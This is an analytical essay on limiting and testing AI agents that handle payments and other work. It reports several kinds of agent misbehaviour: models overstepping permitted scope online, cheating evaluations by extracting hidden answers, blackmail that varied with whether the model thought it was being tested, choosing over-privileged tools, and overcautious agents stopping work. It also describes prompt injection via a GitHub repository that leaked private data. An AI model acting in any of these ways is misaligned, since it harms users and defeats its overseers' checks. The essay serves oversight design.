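| Spending limit | Legitimate payments wait once the limit is reached | Losses below the limit; harm other than lost money |
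| Delayed execution | Slower payments | Mistakes nobody looks for during the delay |
| Automatic stop | False alarms that halt good work | Faults that look like normal business |
| Sampling | Reviewers' time | Rare mistakes and targeted fraud |
| Monitoring by other AI systems | Computing costs and time spent on alerts | Mistakes that the monitor also makes |

**Rate caps** work well when an agent doesn't need its full speed. The invoice firm receives only about 40 invoices a day, so a cap of 80 payments would rarely delay its work but would prevent a faulty agent from making thousands. The larger company can't use a cap this way and has to reduce the delay instead. If it limited its agent to 400 payments a day, it would need 240 such agents to do its work, and together they would restore the exposure that the cap removed.

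**Spending limits** work better against a few large losses. The invoice firm's $20,000 daily limit applies whether the agent makes four payments of $5,000 or 50 payments of $400. But a fraudster who takes $300 a day may never come near the limit, so somebody still has to reconcile the accounts.

Delayed execution gives people time to cancel a payment before the money leaves. The delay must be longer than it takes to notice a mistake. If a company holds payments for one day but takes two days to find errors, its suppliers wait longer and the mistaken payments still go out. Holding only unusual payments, such as the first to a new bank account, would inconvenience fewer suppliers.

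Automatic stops can act within seconds, but only on something that software can measure at once. They can catch an agent paying the same invoice twice or an hourly total that has tripled, but may miss a plausible payment for goods that never arrived. A stop that is too sensitive will halt the agent by mistake, and each hour of that halt delays 4,000 payments. Staff who see many false alarms may also start to ignore them or switch the stop off, as many Claude Code users did with permission requests.

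The company also needs a way to stop the agent and someone who is allowed to use it. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent. The centre's text, republished by New Business, adds that these people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene". Incentives matter because an employee who fears blame for a false alarm will wait too long.

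It helps if people can stop some of an agent's actions without stopping all of them. Clinton describes controls in one of Anthropic's products that let an administrator cut off all the agent's connections to other systems at once, remove access from one group of users, or disable only the actions that change things in one system. With similar controls, the payments company could stop its agent from sending money but let it continue reading and sorting invoices.

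**Sampling** finds widespread faults but usually misses rare ones. If a reviewer spends five hours a day checking 100 randomly chosen payments, and 5% of payments are bad, the reviewer has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one that day. If only 0.1% are bad, the chance is less than 10%, and the reviewer will almost certainly miss a single forged invoice among 96,000 payments. Choosing payments by size or by changes in bank details improves the odds, unless the fraudster knows how to avoid being chosen. *Level Up!* reports that a quarter of the developers surveyed used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention.

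**Monitoring by other AI systems** is the only remedy on the list that can check the contents of every invoice as fast as the agent works. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands and, unlike the testers, did not get worse during long sessions. But it let some through, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also miss the same problems the agent misses.

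An AI monitor can also recreate the approval problem on a smaller scale. If it refers 1% of the larger company's payments to a person, 40 payments need review every hour. At three minutes each, that is two hours of work, so the company needs two people reviewing at all times. Referring 5% would require ten. The company could let the monitor block payments without asking anyone, but then its mistakes would delay payments to suppliers, and someone would have to handle the complaints.

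Since these methods miss different problems, a company will usually want more than one. The invoice firm can get most of the benefit from a rate cap, a spending limit and a check every working morning, which take little work at 40 invoices a day. The larger company needs software that continuously reconciles payments with invoices and stops the agent automatically, because even an attentive person would struggle to meet a 12-minute deadline at three in the morning.

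### When waiting for a person is dangerous

Requiring human approval can also cause harm, since a problem may get worse while the agent waits. *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the networking company Extreme Networks, describes an imaginary agent that finds a faulty setting on a company's network at 2 a.m. The agent checks that its repair is within set limits, makes the change and leaves a full record for someone to review in the morning. Waiting for approval would have left the network unstable for longer.

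The article contrasts this with another agent that repairs a similar fault at 4 a.m. but also makes three other changes that are broader than intended. Its limits don't require it to flag them, so the person who reads the logs in the morning assumes that all is well. Extreme Networks has a commercial interest in automated networks, and both agents are hypothetical, but the contrast is useful. The first agent could reasonably act without approval because it could make only certain kinds of repair, and a person could later see everything it had done.

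Whether an agent should wait for a person depends on the cost of waiting and the cost of a wrong action. Suppose an outage costs a company $1,000 a minute and an engineer needs 30 minutes to respond, so waiting costs $30,000. If a bad repair would cost $500,000, the agent should act alone only if its chance of making one is below 6%. This assumes that the engineer wouldn't make the same mistake, which a company can't take for granted, since Knight's engineers made their problem worse.

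Letting an agent stop something is often worth the risk, even if it may not start it again. If an agent sees that a supplier's bank details have changed overnight, it can hold the next payment until the head of accounts has phoned the supplier. A mistaken hold makes one payment late, while a missed fraud might cost the firm $5,000. The firm could reasonably let the agent hold payments at any hour without asking, but require a person to release them.

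Stopping can also cause harm. An agent that holds the firm's whole payroll because one account number looks odd could leave some employees unable to pay their rent. Someone could also trigger holds on purpose to damage a competitor, for example by sending the firm forged notices that the competitor's bank details have changed. The firm could limit how many payments the agent may hold without approval, just as it limits how many the agent may send.

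## What it takes to show that a system is as reliable as a person

The invoice firm could relax some of these limits if it knew that its agent made no more mistakes than the clerk. Under the equal-results version of the human-equivalence test, the agent could then work alone. This version at least requires evidence about the agent itself, but the firm still has to decide which mistakes to count and how many trials are enough.

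### Average performance and rare failures

Suppose the clerk misdirects ten of every 10,000 payments, and suppliers return all ten. The agent misdirects only two, but one goes to a fraudster who keeps $5,000. The agent has a lower error rate but causes a larger loss, so the firm needs to know how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen. The worst failures are usually rare, so the firm will have the least evidence about them.

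An agent also looks less capable when it has to be more reliable. METR, the evaluation organisation that examined the Hugging Face attack, tests AI models on software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. That horizon is at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in early 2026. Its 80% horizon is only a little over three hours, according to a second-hand report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

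Even 80% is far too low for paying invoices. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The two published thresholds give a rough idea of what it might be. METR assumes that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer, and a curve through both of Mythos Preview's figures has roughly this formula, where *t* is the task's length in hours:

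*success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/16)^0.83)*

The curve reaches 99% at about four minutes, but this figure is only illustrative because the curve may not hold for such short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. The true 99% horizon could therefore be quite different.

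An average also doesn't show which tasks fail. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By type of work, the estimates range from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. If the invoice agent's failures were similarly concentrated, say in handwritten invoices, the firm could give those to the clerk.

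Someone also has to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. An invoice agent could likewise mark every invoice in its inbox as matched without checking them, and a firm that counted only finished invoices would count every one as a success.

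METR's horizons are given in human working time, but they don't show whether models are as reliable as people. The human times measure how hard a task is, and METR calculates most of them from successful attempts only. A person might also fail at one three-hour task in five. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The longest tasks often have no measured human time. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest.

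### The rule of three

The firm needs a lot of trials to measure rare failures. Suppose the agent handles *n* trial invoices without a mistake. If its true failure rate were *p* and the trials were independent, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

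The table shows how many clean trials are needed to rule out different failure rates, and how long it would take to collect them from real payments. The invoice firm makes 40 payments a working day, and the larger payments company makes 4,000 an hour.

| To show a failure rate below | Clean trials needed | Invoice firm | Larger company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7.5 working days | 4.5 minutes |
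| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 75 working days | 45 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 years | 7.5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 300 years | About a month |

The clerk misdirects one payment in 1,000, so 3,000 trials without a misdirected payment would be good evidence that the agent is no worse in this respect. But even an agent with half her error rate would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a mistake.

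If the agent made one mistake, the firm would need about 4,700 trials to reach the same conclusion, and if it made five, about 10,500. An agent with half the clerk's error rate would pass the 10,500-trial test only 57% of the time, so failing it would be weak evidence that the agent is worse than the clerk.

The clerk's error rate is also uncertain. If she made ten such mistakes in her last 10,000 payments, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 in 10,000. A firm that measures its agent carefully but has only an impression of its clerk's error rate can't say which is more reliable.

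Waiting for evidence is impractical when the failure is a rare disaster. To show from experience alone that the chance of a hidden instruction emptying the account is below the finance director's guess of one in 20 per year, the firm would need 60 years without such a fraud. It can learn faster by attacking the agent with forged invoices, but 3,000 failed attacks would show only that attacks like those rarely work.

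### Why a clean record can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the real work, that they are independent, and that the failure rate doesn't change. Trials of AI agents often break all of these assumptions.

The firm might test its agent on last year's invoices, but these would not include fraud aimed at the agent, because no fraudster yet knew that an agent would read them. Trials can differ from the real work even without an attacker. METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score most of them, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to data from inside OpenAI and Google, the research tasks agents reliably complete are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's benchmark suggest.

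Trials are not independent when they resemble each other. Suppose the firm creates 30,000 trial invoices by making 100 small variations of each of 300 originals. An agent that misreads one variation will probably misread many of the others. If the correlation between results for variations of the same original is 0.5, the trials give about as much evidence as 30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or 594, independent ones. If the agent made no errors, the firm could then rule out only failure rates above about one in 200, instead of one in 10,000. The firm would get much better evidence from the same effort by using more originals and fewer variations of each.

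The larger company can collect 30,000 real payments overnight, but this sample has a similar weakness because a single night may not include a public holiday, a month-end rush or a new type of fraud.

The failure rate can also change whenever the developer updates the model. If that happens every two months, the invoice firm makes only about 1,700 payments with each version. Even if the agent made no mistakes, that would be too few payments to show a failure rate below about one in 560. The firm can rerun its old trial invoices after each update, but they become less informative if somebody keeps adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes them.

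A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was probably being evaluated. This doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. But if it did, more trials of the same kind would only make the firm more confident in the wrong figure. Trial invoices should therefore arrive in the ordinary inbox, mixed with real ones, while the software around the agent blocks any trial payments.

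### The driving standard and its evidence

Lawmakers and researchers have developed the comparison with people furthest in driving. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare safety principles for self-driving vehicles. Under section 2, ministers must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

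The Act therefore specifies which drivers the machine must match. Average drivers would be an easier standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. British criminal law already held people to a similar standard. A driver is guilty of careless driving if her driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. An equivalent rule for the invoice agent would compare it with a clerk who checks every purchase order, even if the firm's own clerk sometimes skips one.

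*Driving to Safety*, by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016), estimates how much evidence it would take to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they did no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the cars would need to travel 8.8 billion miles.

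Driverless fleets have grown since then, and researchers can also get results sooner by counting less severe crashes, which happen more often. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless taxis. Compared with the human benchmark, the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

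This is strong evidence about injuries, but it doesn't settle the question of deaths, because human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The benchmark also describes ordinary traffic in the cities where Waymo operates, so it includes drivers who are neither careful nor competent. The margin is large enough that the taxis may well meet the stricter standard too, but the study doesn't test this directly. Although most of the researchers worked for Waymo, outsiders can check some of the figures because US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the regulator.

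This kind of comparison is possible because driving, though difficult, is a narrow task. Crashes leave damage that people can count, and the police have recorded human crashes for decades. But an office assistant might summarise a contract in the morning and book flights in the afternoon, and nobody records how often people make mistakes at either. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that people may not even agree on whether someone did a piece of work well. He thinks this is partly why long tasks are hard to use for testing AI.

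METR has started to include work that needs more judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of these tasks asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

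Employers can also judge agents by the standard they set for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. This comparison is closer to the equal-results test than METR's horizons are, but it measures the quality of the work, and an agent could do excellent work while using access it should not have used.

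### Counting how often agents overstep

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives one of the few counts of agents exceeding their permitted scope on the live internet. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times in a cyber-security exercise. In ten of the runs, in July 2026, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI found no evidence that this caused real-world harm.

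Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent and equally likely to include such an action, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14%. The interval uses Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest textbook formula for small proportions.

But the models didn't all have the same chance:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
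| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall figure therefore depends on how many times AISI ran each model. If AISI had run only Mythos 5, the figure might have been about 21%. The 44 clean runs of the other five models don't show that those models are safe, either. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, and with fewer than nine runs per model on average, we can learn very little about any one model.

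The runs also influenced each other, because some later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained activity. The exercise therefore provides less information than 122 independent runs would, and the interval understates the uncertainty.

Even a precise rate for this exercise would not estimate everyday risk. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyber attacks. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to limit their internet use. AISI can't yet say how likely the behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agents believed that the situation was real. The invoice agent has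 different tools and an easier task, so its rate could be far lower, but the firm can't calculate that rate from this exercise.

In another test, run by the research company SemiAnalysis, models broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 cyber-security trials (98%), according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report. The figure in AISI's exercise was 8%, but the two don't contradict each other, because breaking a task rule may be much less serious than acting against outsiders. A manager who reads that agents "overstep" in 8% or 98% of cases needs to know what the testers counted.

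### The missing human figure

Neither test included people. If AISI had given 122 security professionals the same challenge, open internet access and faulty instructions, some of them might also have done things AISI hadn't authorised. Perhaps none would have, since they could lose their jobs or be prosecuted. Without a rate for people to compare with the agents' 8%, we can't tell whether the agents were less trustworthy, or by how much.

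No published study appears to give people and agents the same permissions and measure how often each group oversteps them. Researchers could run one by hiring contractors, giving them and the agents identical accounts in a simulated company, and including files that nobody needs for the assigned work. They would count how often each group opened those files, without telling the participants what the study measured.

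If agents overstepped in 8% of sessions and people in 2%, researchers would need about 200 sessions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. According to Lee, METR pays its human programmers at least $50 an hour. At that price, 200 eight-hour human sessions would cost $80,000, which a large AI developer could easily afford. Detecting a difference between rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 would take thousands of sessions from each group and cost millions of dollars.

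The result would still need careful interpretation. People may behave better in a study than they would after five years in a job, and a contractor has no grudge against a simulated company. Some of the people might also guess that it was a test, as the agents might.

The invoice firm has an easier problem, because its task is narrow and it can count misdirected payments. It could mix 200 forged invoices into several weeks of real ones and have the clerk and the agent each process them all without seeing the other's answers. If the clerk missed 10 forgeries and the agent missed 30, the firm would have good reason not to let the agent pay invoices on its own. If the agent missed only 2, that would support giving it more freedom, at least where the risk is forgeries like these. The test wouldn't measure how well either of them catches kinds of fraud it left out, so the firm's possible losses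 from those would still depend on the daily cap.

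## Limiting access by task and by consequence

The firm can also set the agent's permissions by asking what the job requires and what would happen if the agent made a mistake or someone misled it. Neither question requires comparing the agent to a person.

### What the task requires

The principle of least privilege doesn't tell the firm how to work out what access a task needs. If the agent acts for a user, the firm can apply an intersection rule: the agent may do something only if the user has the right to do it and the task calls for it. In the notation of sets:

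*agent's permissions = user's rights ∩ task's scope*

The ceiling version of the human-equivalence test uses only the user's rights. Suppose the clerk tells the agent to pay the week's invoices. The table shows how the intersection rule applies to four permissions.

| Permission | Does the clerk have it? | Does the task call for it? | Does the agent get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
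| Pay a listed supplier up to $5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open the payroll screen | Yes, left over from her predecessor | No | No |
| Pay an $8,000 invoice alone | No | Yes, if one arrives | No |

The rule keeps the agent out of the payroll even though nobody has removed the clerk's leftover access to it. The agent has to pass an $8,000 invoice to a manager, as the clerk would.

*Overlaying Governance* proposes that whenever an agent attempts an action, software check the action against both the agent's identity and the authority it has received. The user can attach conditions to that authority; an employee might let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent runs inside the company's network. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the scope has to narrow at each step. The invoice agent could give a translation agent access to one invoice in Polish, but could never give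 it more access than it has itself.

The firm can also set the agent's permissions separately for each task. Suppose the head of accounts asks the agent why the firm paid a supplier twice in March. The agent needs to read that supplier's invoices and payments, but it doesn't need to pay anyone. If one of the old invoices contains a hidden instruction to send money, the agent can't obey it because it has no payment tool. The agent's access to the records ends once it has answered.

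Firms rarely limit employees' access by task, because someone would have to process a request each time an employee switched tasks. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that agents avoid this problem, because their tasks arrive as text and software can read each one and decide what access the task needs.

### A trial of task-based permissions

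Noyan tested this on 600 written tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task came with a list of the permissions it needed, out of 15 possible, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. The system grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, a classifier that reads the task description predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids it in combination with the others. The classifier was a small language model, which Noyan trained on 500 of the tasks and tested on the remaining 100.

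To measure the benefit, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, for a total of 31 across all 15. Limiting each task to its department's role removed 27.9% of this weight, and adding the classifier raised that to 84.4%. Even a perfect system could have removed only about 86%, because the tasks needed some access. The permissions that the system left weighed 4.85 on average, of which only about 0.53 was unnecessary.

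But in 23% of the test tasks, the system would have withheld at least one permission the agent needed. Noyan had decided in advance that the classifier would be ready for use only if this happened in fewer than 10% of tasks and at least 90% of the permissions it granted were needed (a precision of at least 0.90). None of the settings met both conditions.

At the same settings, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small classifier. But it granted an unnecessary one in 42% of tasks, compared with 23%. A firm would prefer the small classifier if it worries mainly about attacks, and Haiku if it worries mainly about interrupted work.

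Better classifiers may not solve the problem, because some of the permissions were too broad. Permission to read the database accounted for about a third of the weighted unnecessary access because it covered both harmless and sensitive records. At the invoice firm, "read the accounts database" would cover both purchase orders and salaries. Splitting it into two permissions would help more than predicting more accurately whether a task needs the whole database.

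The rules against dangerous combinations made no difference while the classifier was working. When Noyan took the classifier away, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted access in three departments, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair, but failed because the department's role included both. Software could instead block an agent only when it tries to use the second permission, but Noyan didn't test this.

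All the tasks were legitimate, so the trial doesn't show how the system would handle an attack. Someone who can alter a task description may be able to get extra permissions, because the classifier relies on that description. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments, which may have made the test easier.

The invoice agent has one narrow job, so the firm can list its permissions by hand. An office assistant whose tasks change every hour would benefit more from a classifier. But if the results carried over to this assistant, 11 or 12 of every 50 tasks it received in a week would stall, and staff would have to sort them out.

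### When an agent can choose its tools

An agent may use more power than a task needs even when the firm meant it to have every one of its tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all complete the task, three with limited privileges and three with broader ones. In one, the agent had to change an employee's manager. It could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks.

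The limited tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted how often an agent used a broader tool before it had tried all the limited ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.

Errors made agents more likely to choose an overly broad tool. GPT-5.2 chose one straight away in five scenarios, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. If the invoice agent had access to a bulk-transfer function that skipped the supplier list, it might likewise use it when the bank's ordinary payment function timed out. An impatient clerk might do the same, and since the study didn't test people, it can't show whether agents are more prone to this than people are.

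After one small model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of choosing overly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes some sense, because a request to change an employee's manager is harmless and the model has no reason to refuse it. When Yang and colleagues trained models specifically to prefer limited tools, Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27%.

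Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". For Qwen3.5-397B, the share of scenarios in which it moved to a broader tool too early fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. But the model often tried each limited tool only once before using a broader one, even though every limited tool would have worked on the second attempt.

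Combining the labels with an instruction to follow least privilege worked better. Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of the scenarios without a broader tool, up from 18.8%. It still did not do this in almost half of them, so the invoice firm would do better to leave the bulk-transfer function out of the agent's tools.

A limited tool could do the job in every scenario, but in real work it sometimes can't, and switching to a broader one may be reasonable. The results therefore show a tendency to use broader tools, but they don't measure how often agents misuse their access at work.

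### Permissions that combine

Permissions that are each necessary can together allow something the firm never intended. The invoice agent may need to read email from strangers, look up suppliers' bank details and email suppliers with questions. With all three permissions, it could obey an instruction hidden in an email to send every supplier's bank details to a fraudster. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta".

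*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a reported case involving GitHub, a site where programmers store code. A malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. An agent asked to summarise the open issues in one repository needs only two read-only tools. But one common type of GitHub access token can give it about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access.

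An agent can also approve access that it doesn't hold. Suppose the firm's IT department has an agent that decides who may read the payroll. The agent can't open the payroll itself, so a review of its own access would show nothing alarming. But anyone who can influence its decisions may be able to read the payroll.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, offers a way to look for both problems. The theory starts with a measure of how far apart two actions are in an organisation:

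*distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)*

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. It is 0 if they share only the whole firm and 1 if they are in the same department. *F* ranges from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive, and the formula uses the higher of the two resources' values. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero. Parisel calls this measure a "compositional blast radius", but unlike the usual blast radius, it doesn't estimate damage.

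One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can message each other. In the theory, this influence counts only if the greatest distance between the relevant actions reaches a threshold the organisation chooses. For a shared file or queue, the relevant actions are everything the first agent can write and everything the second can read. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

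A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

1. No two actions within any agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a set limit.
2. The organisation has explicitly allowed every influence of one agent on another that reaches the threshold.
3. No agent can influence, or come under the influence of, another agent whose access it approves, and no chain of influence joins areas that the organisation wants to keep apart.

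Suppose an agent in the finance department writes the monthly report and asks to read the payroll. It puts its reasons in a request queue, and the IT department's agent reads them and decides. The report and the queue are in different departments, so *D* is 0. If the queue has an *F* of 1.5 because it controls access, and the report's *F* is lower, the distance is 1.5 × 2^−1, or 0.75.

The firm sets its threshold at 0.5. This counts influence between departments, where the distance is at least 0.5, but excludes influence within a department, where it is at most 0.25. The finance agent therefore counts as influencing the IT agent, which decides on the finance agent's access. This breaks the third condition, even if each agent has only the permissions its job needs. The firm could have a person decide instead, or have the IT agent rely on personnel records that the finance agent can't edit.

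Nobody appears to have tested the theory on a real organisation. Parisel proves that the distance measure is mathematically consistent and works through an invented company with ten agents, but doesn't show that the arrangements it flags lead to harm. The measure could flag far too many arrangements, because it treats any influence one agent might have over another as if it could use all the other's abilities. It could also miss some problems, because reading a record and deleting it have a distance of zero and the theory takes no account of time. For now, the theory is most useful as a reason to ask which agents can influence the decisions that control access.

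### What happens if the agent is wrong

The firm can also assume that the agent will eventually make a mistake or fall for a trick, and limit its access according to the consequences. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists several properties to consider before handing a task to an agent. They include criticality, which covers how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be, and reversibility. Making a financial trade, deleting a database and emailing an outsider are its examples of irreversible tasks, while drafting an email and flagging a database entry are reversible. The framework recommends stricter controls on irreversible tasks.

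Criticality can be low when blast radius is high, and vice versa, because criticality depends on the task and blast radius depends on the permissions. Asking a supplier for a missing delivery note is trivial, but if the agent does it with a login that can also make payments, a misled agent could lose the firm $20,000 in a day. Paying the firm's electricity bill on the final day is critical, even if the bill is only $300 and the agent can pay nobody else.

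Tomašev and colleagues also consider verifiability, or how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. Ordinary software can instantly check whether an invoice and a purchase order show the same amount, but someone might have to walk to the storeroom to check whether 40 boxes of paper arrived. Two payments of the same size can therefore deserve different treatment, even if the firm can cancel both until the evening.

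Government advice also supports limiting consequences. Guidance issued in May 2026 by cyber-security agencies from five countries recommends deploying agents gradually and restricting them to low-risk tasks. In one of its examples, a patching agent deletes firewall logs for a malicious insider. The agent needed access to change software on company devices, but not to change the logs. Without access to the logs, the same misleading request would have done much less harm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises deciding beforehand who can stop an agent. This helps when damage builds up over time, but not when a single email gives away a secret.

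Anthropic's four review questions cover untrusted content, the agent's powers, possible damage and traceability, and they can also be used without comparing the agent to a person. Clinton's team counted the incident-response agent's logs as trusted content. Other firms should be careful about doing the same, because logs often contain text typed by outsiders, such as search terms. Being able to tell the agent's actions from a user's affects whether anyone can trace the damage, but doesn't reduce it.

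A review can also miss what agents do together. After this agent got a newer model but kept the same permissions, it asked a second agent to write a fix. The original damage estimate had covered only what the first agent could do by itself. The two agents could already message each other before the upgrade, so a review based on Parisel's definitions could have considered the second agent's abilities then.

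The company wrote this account itself, about an agent that runs on the company's own model, and companies are more likely to publish cases that turned out well. The account shows how a company can use the questions, but it isn't independent evidence that using them catches most problems.

### Where the criteria run into trouble

For some tasks, it is impossible to specify in advance what access the agent will need. If the finance director asks an agent why the firm's costs have risen, the agent might start with invoices, find something relevant in a contract and then need the overtime records. Access to invoices alone would stop the investigation early, while access to everything that might be relevant would include most of the firm's files.

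Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose "elastic" least privilege for such work. The agent starts with a little access and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Each loan uses up part of a budget that refills slowly. The price depends partly on the power of the access, for which they suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. For the three properties of the lethal trifecta, the multiplier is:

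*multiplier = 1 / (1 − k/3)*

Here *k* is the number of these properties that the agent's session already has. In the cost investigation, reading invoices from strangers gives a multiplier of 1.5, and opening confidential contracts raises it to 3. If the agent then asks to send email outside the firm, the software refuses, however much budget remains. Giving up access to the contracts first wouldn't help, because the agent has already read them.

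This is a research proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. The same three researchers worked on the experiment with labelled tools, but that tested only whether agents respond to visible costs, not whether they can finish their work under an enforced budget.

The rule about contracts also addresses a weakness in judging access by reversibility. An agent that has read a supplier's prices can't unread them in the middle of a task, and once it has sent them to a competitor, the firm can't get them back. A manager who asks only whether the firm can undo the agent's changes will miss this risk, because reading a file changes nothing. Tomašev and colleagues cover part of this under "contextuality", meaning how much background information a task requires and how sensitive that information is. Before granting read access, the firm should consider what the agent could do with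 the information afterwards.

Other actions look reversible until someone relies on them. Suppose an agent changes a supplier's bank details on Monday morning, and the head of accounts changes them back on Tuesday. The record is correct again, but Monday evening's payment has gone to the wrong account. An agent can withdraw someone's access to a folder an hour after granting it, but by then that person may have copied the files. Even a draft email is harmless only if the clerk reads it before sending it. The firm should therefore ask what other people or systems will do with the result of an action before anyone can correct it.

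Cautious limits also make agents less useful. In the experiment with labelled tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved too early to a broader tool in only 1.5% of scenarios when it had no labels or special instruction, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each limited tool once, got three temporary errors and stopped, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the broader tools. An instruction that included advice to retry raised its completion rate to 32%. An invoice agent that behaved like this would be safe, but temporary errors in the bank's system one morning could leave most of the day's suppliers unpaid.

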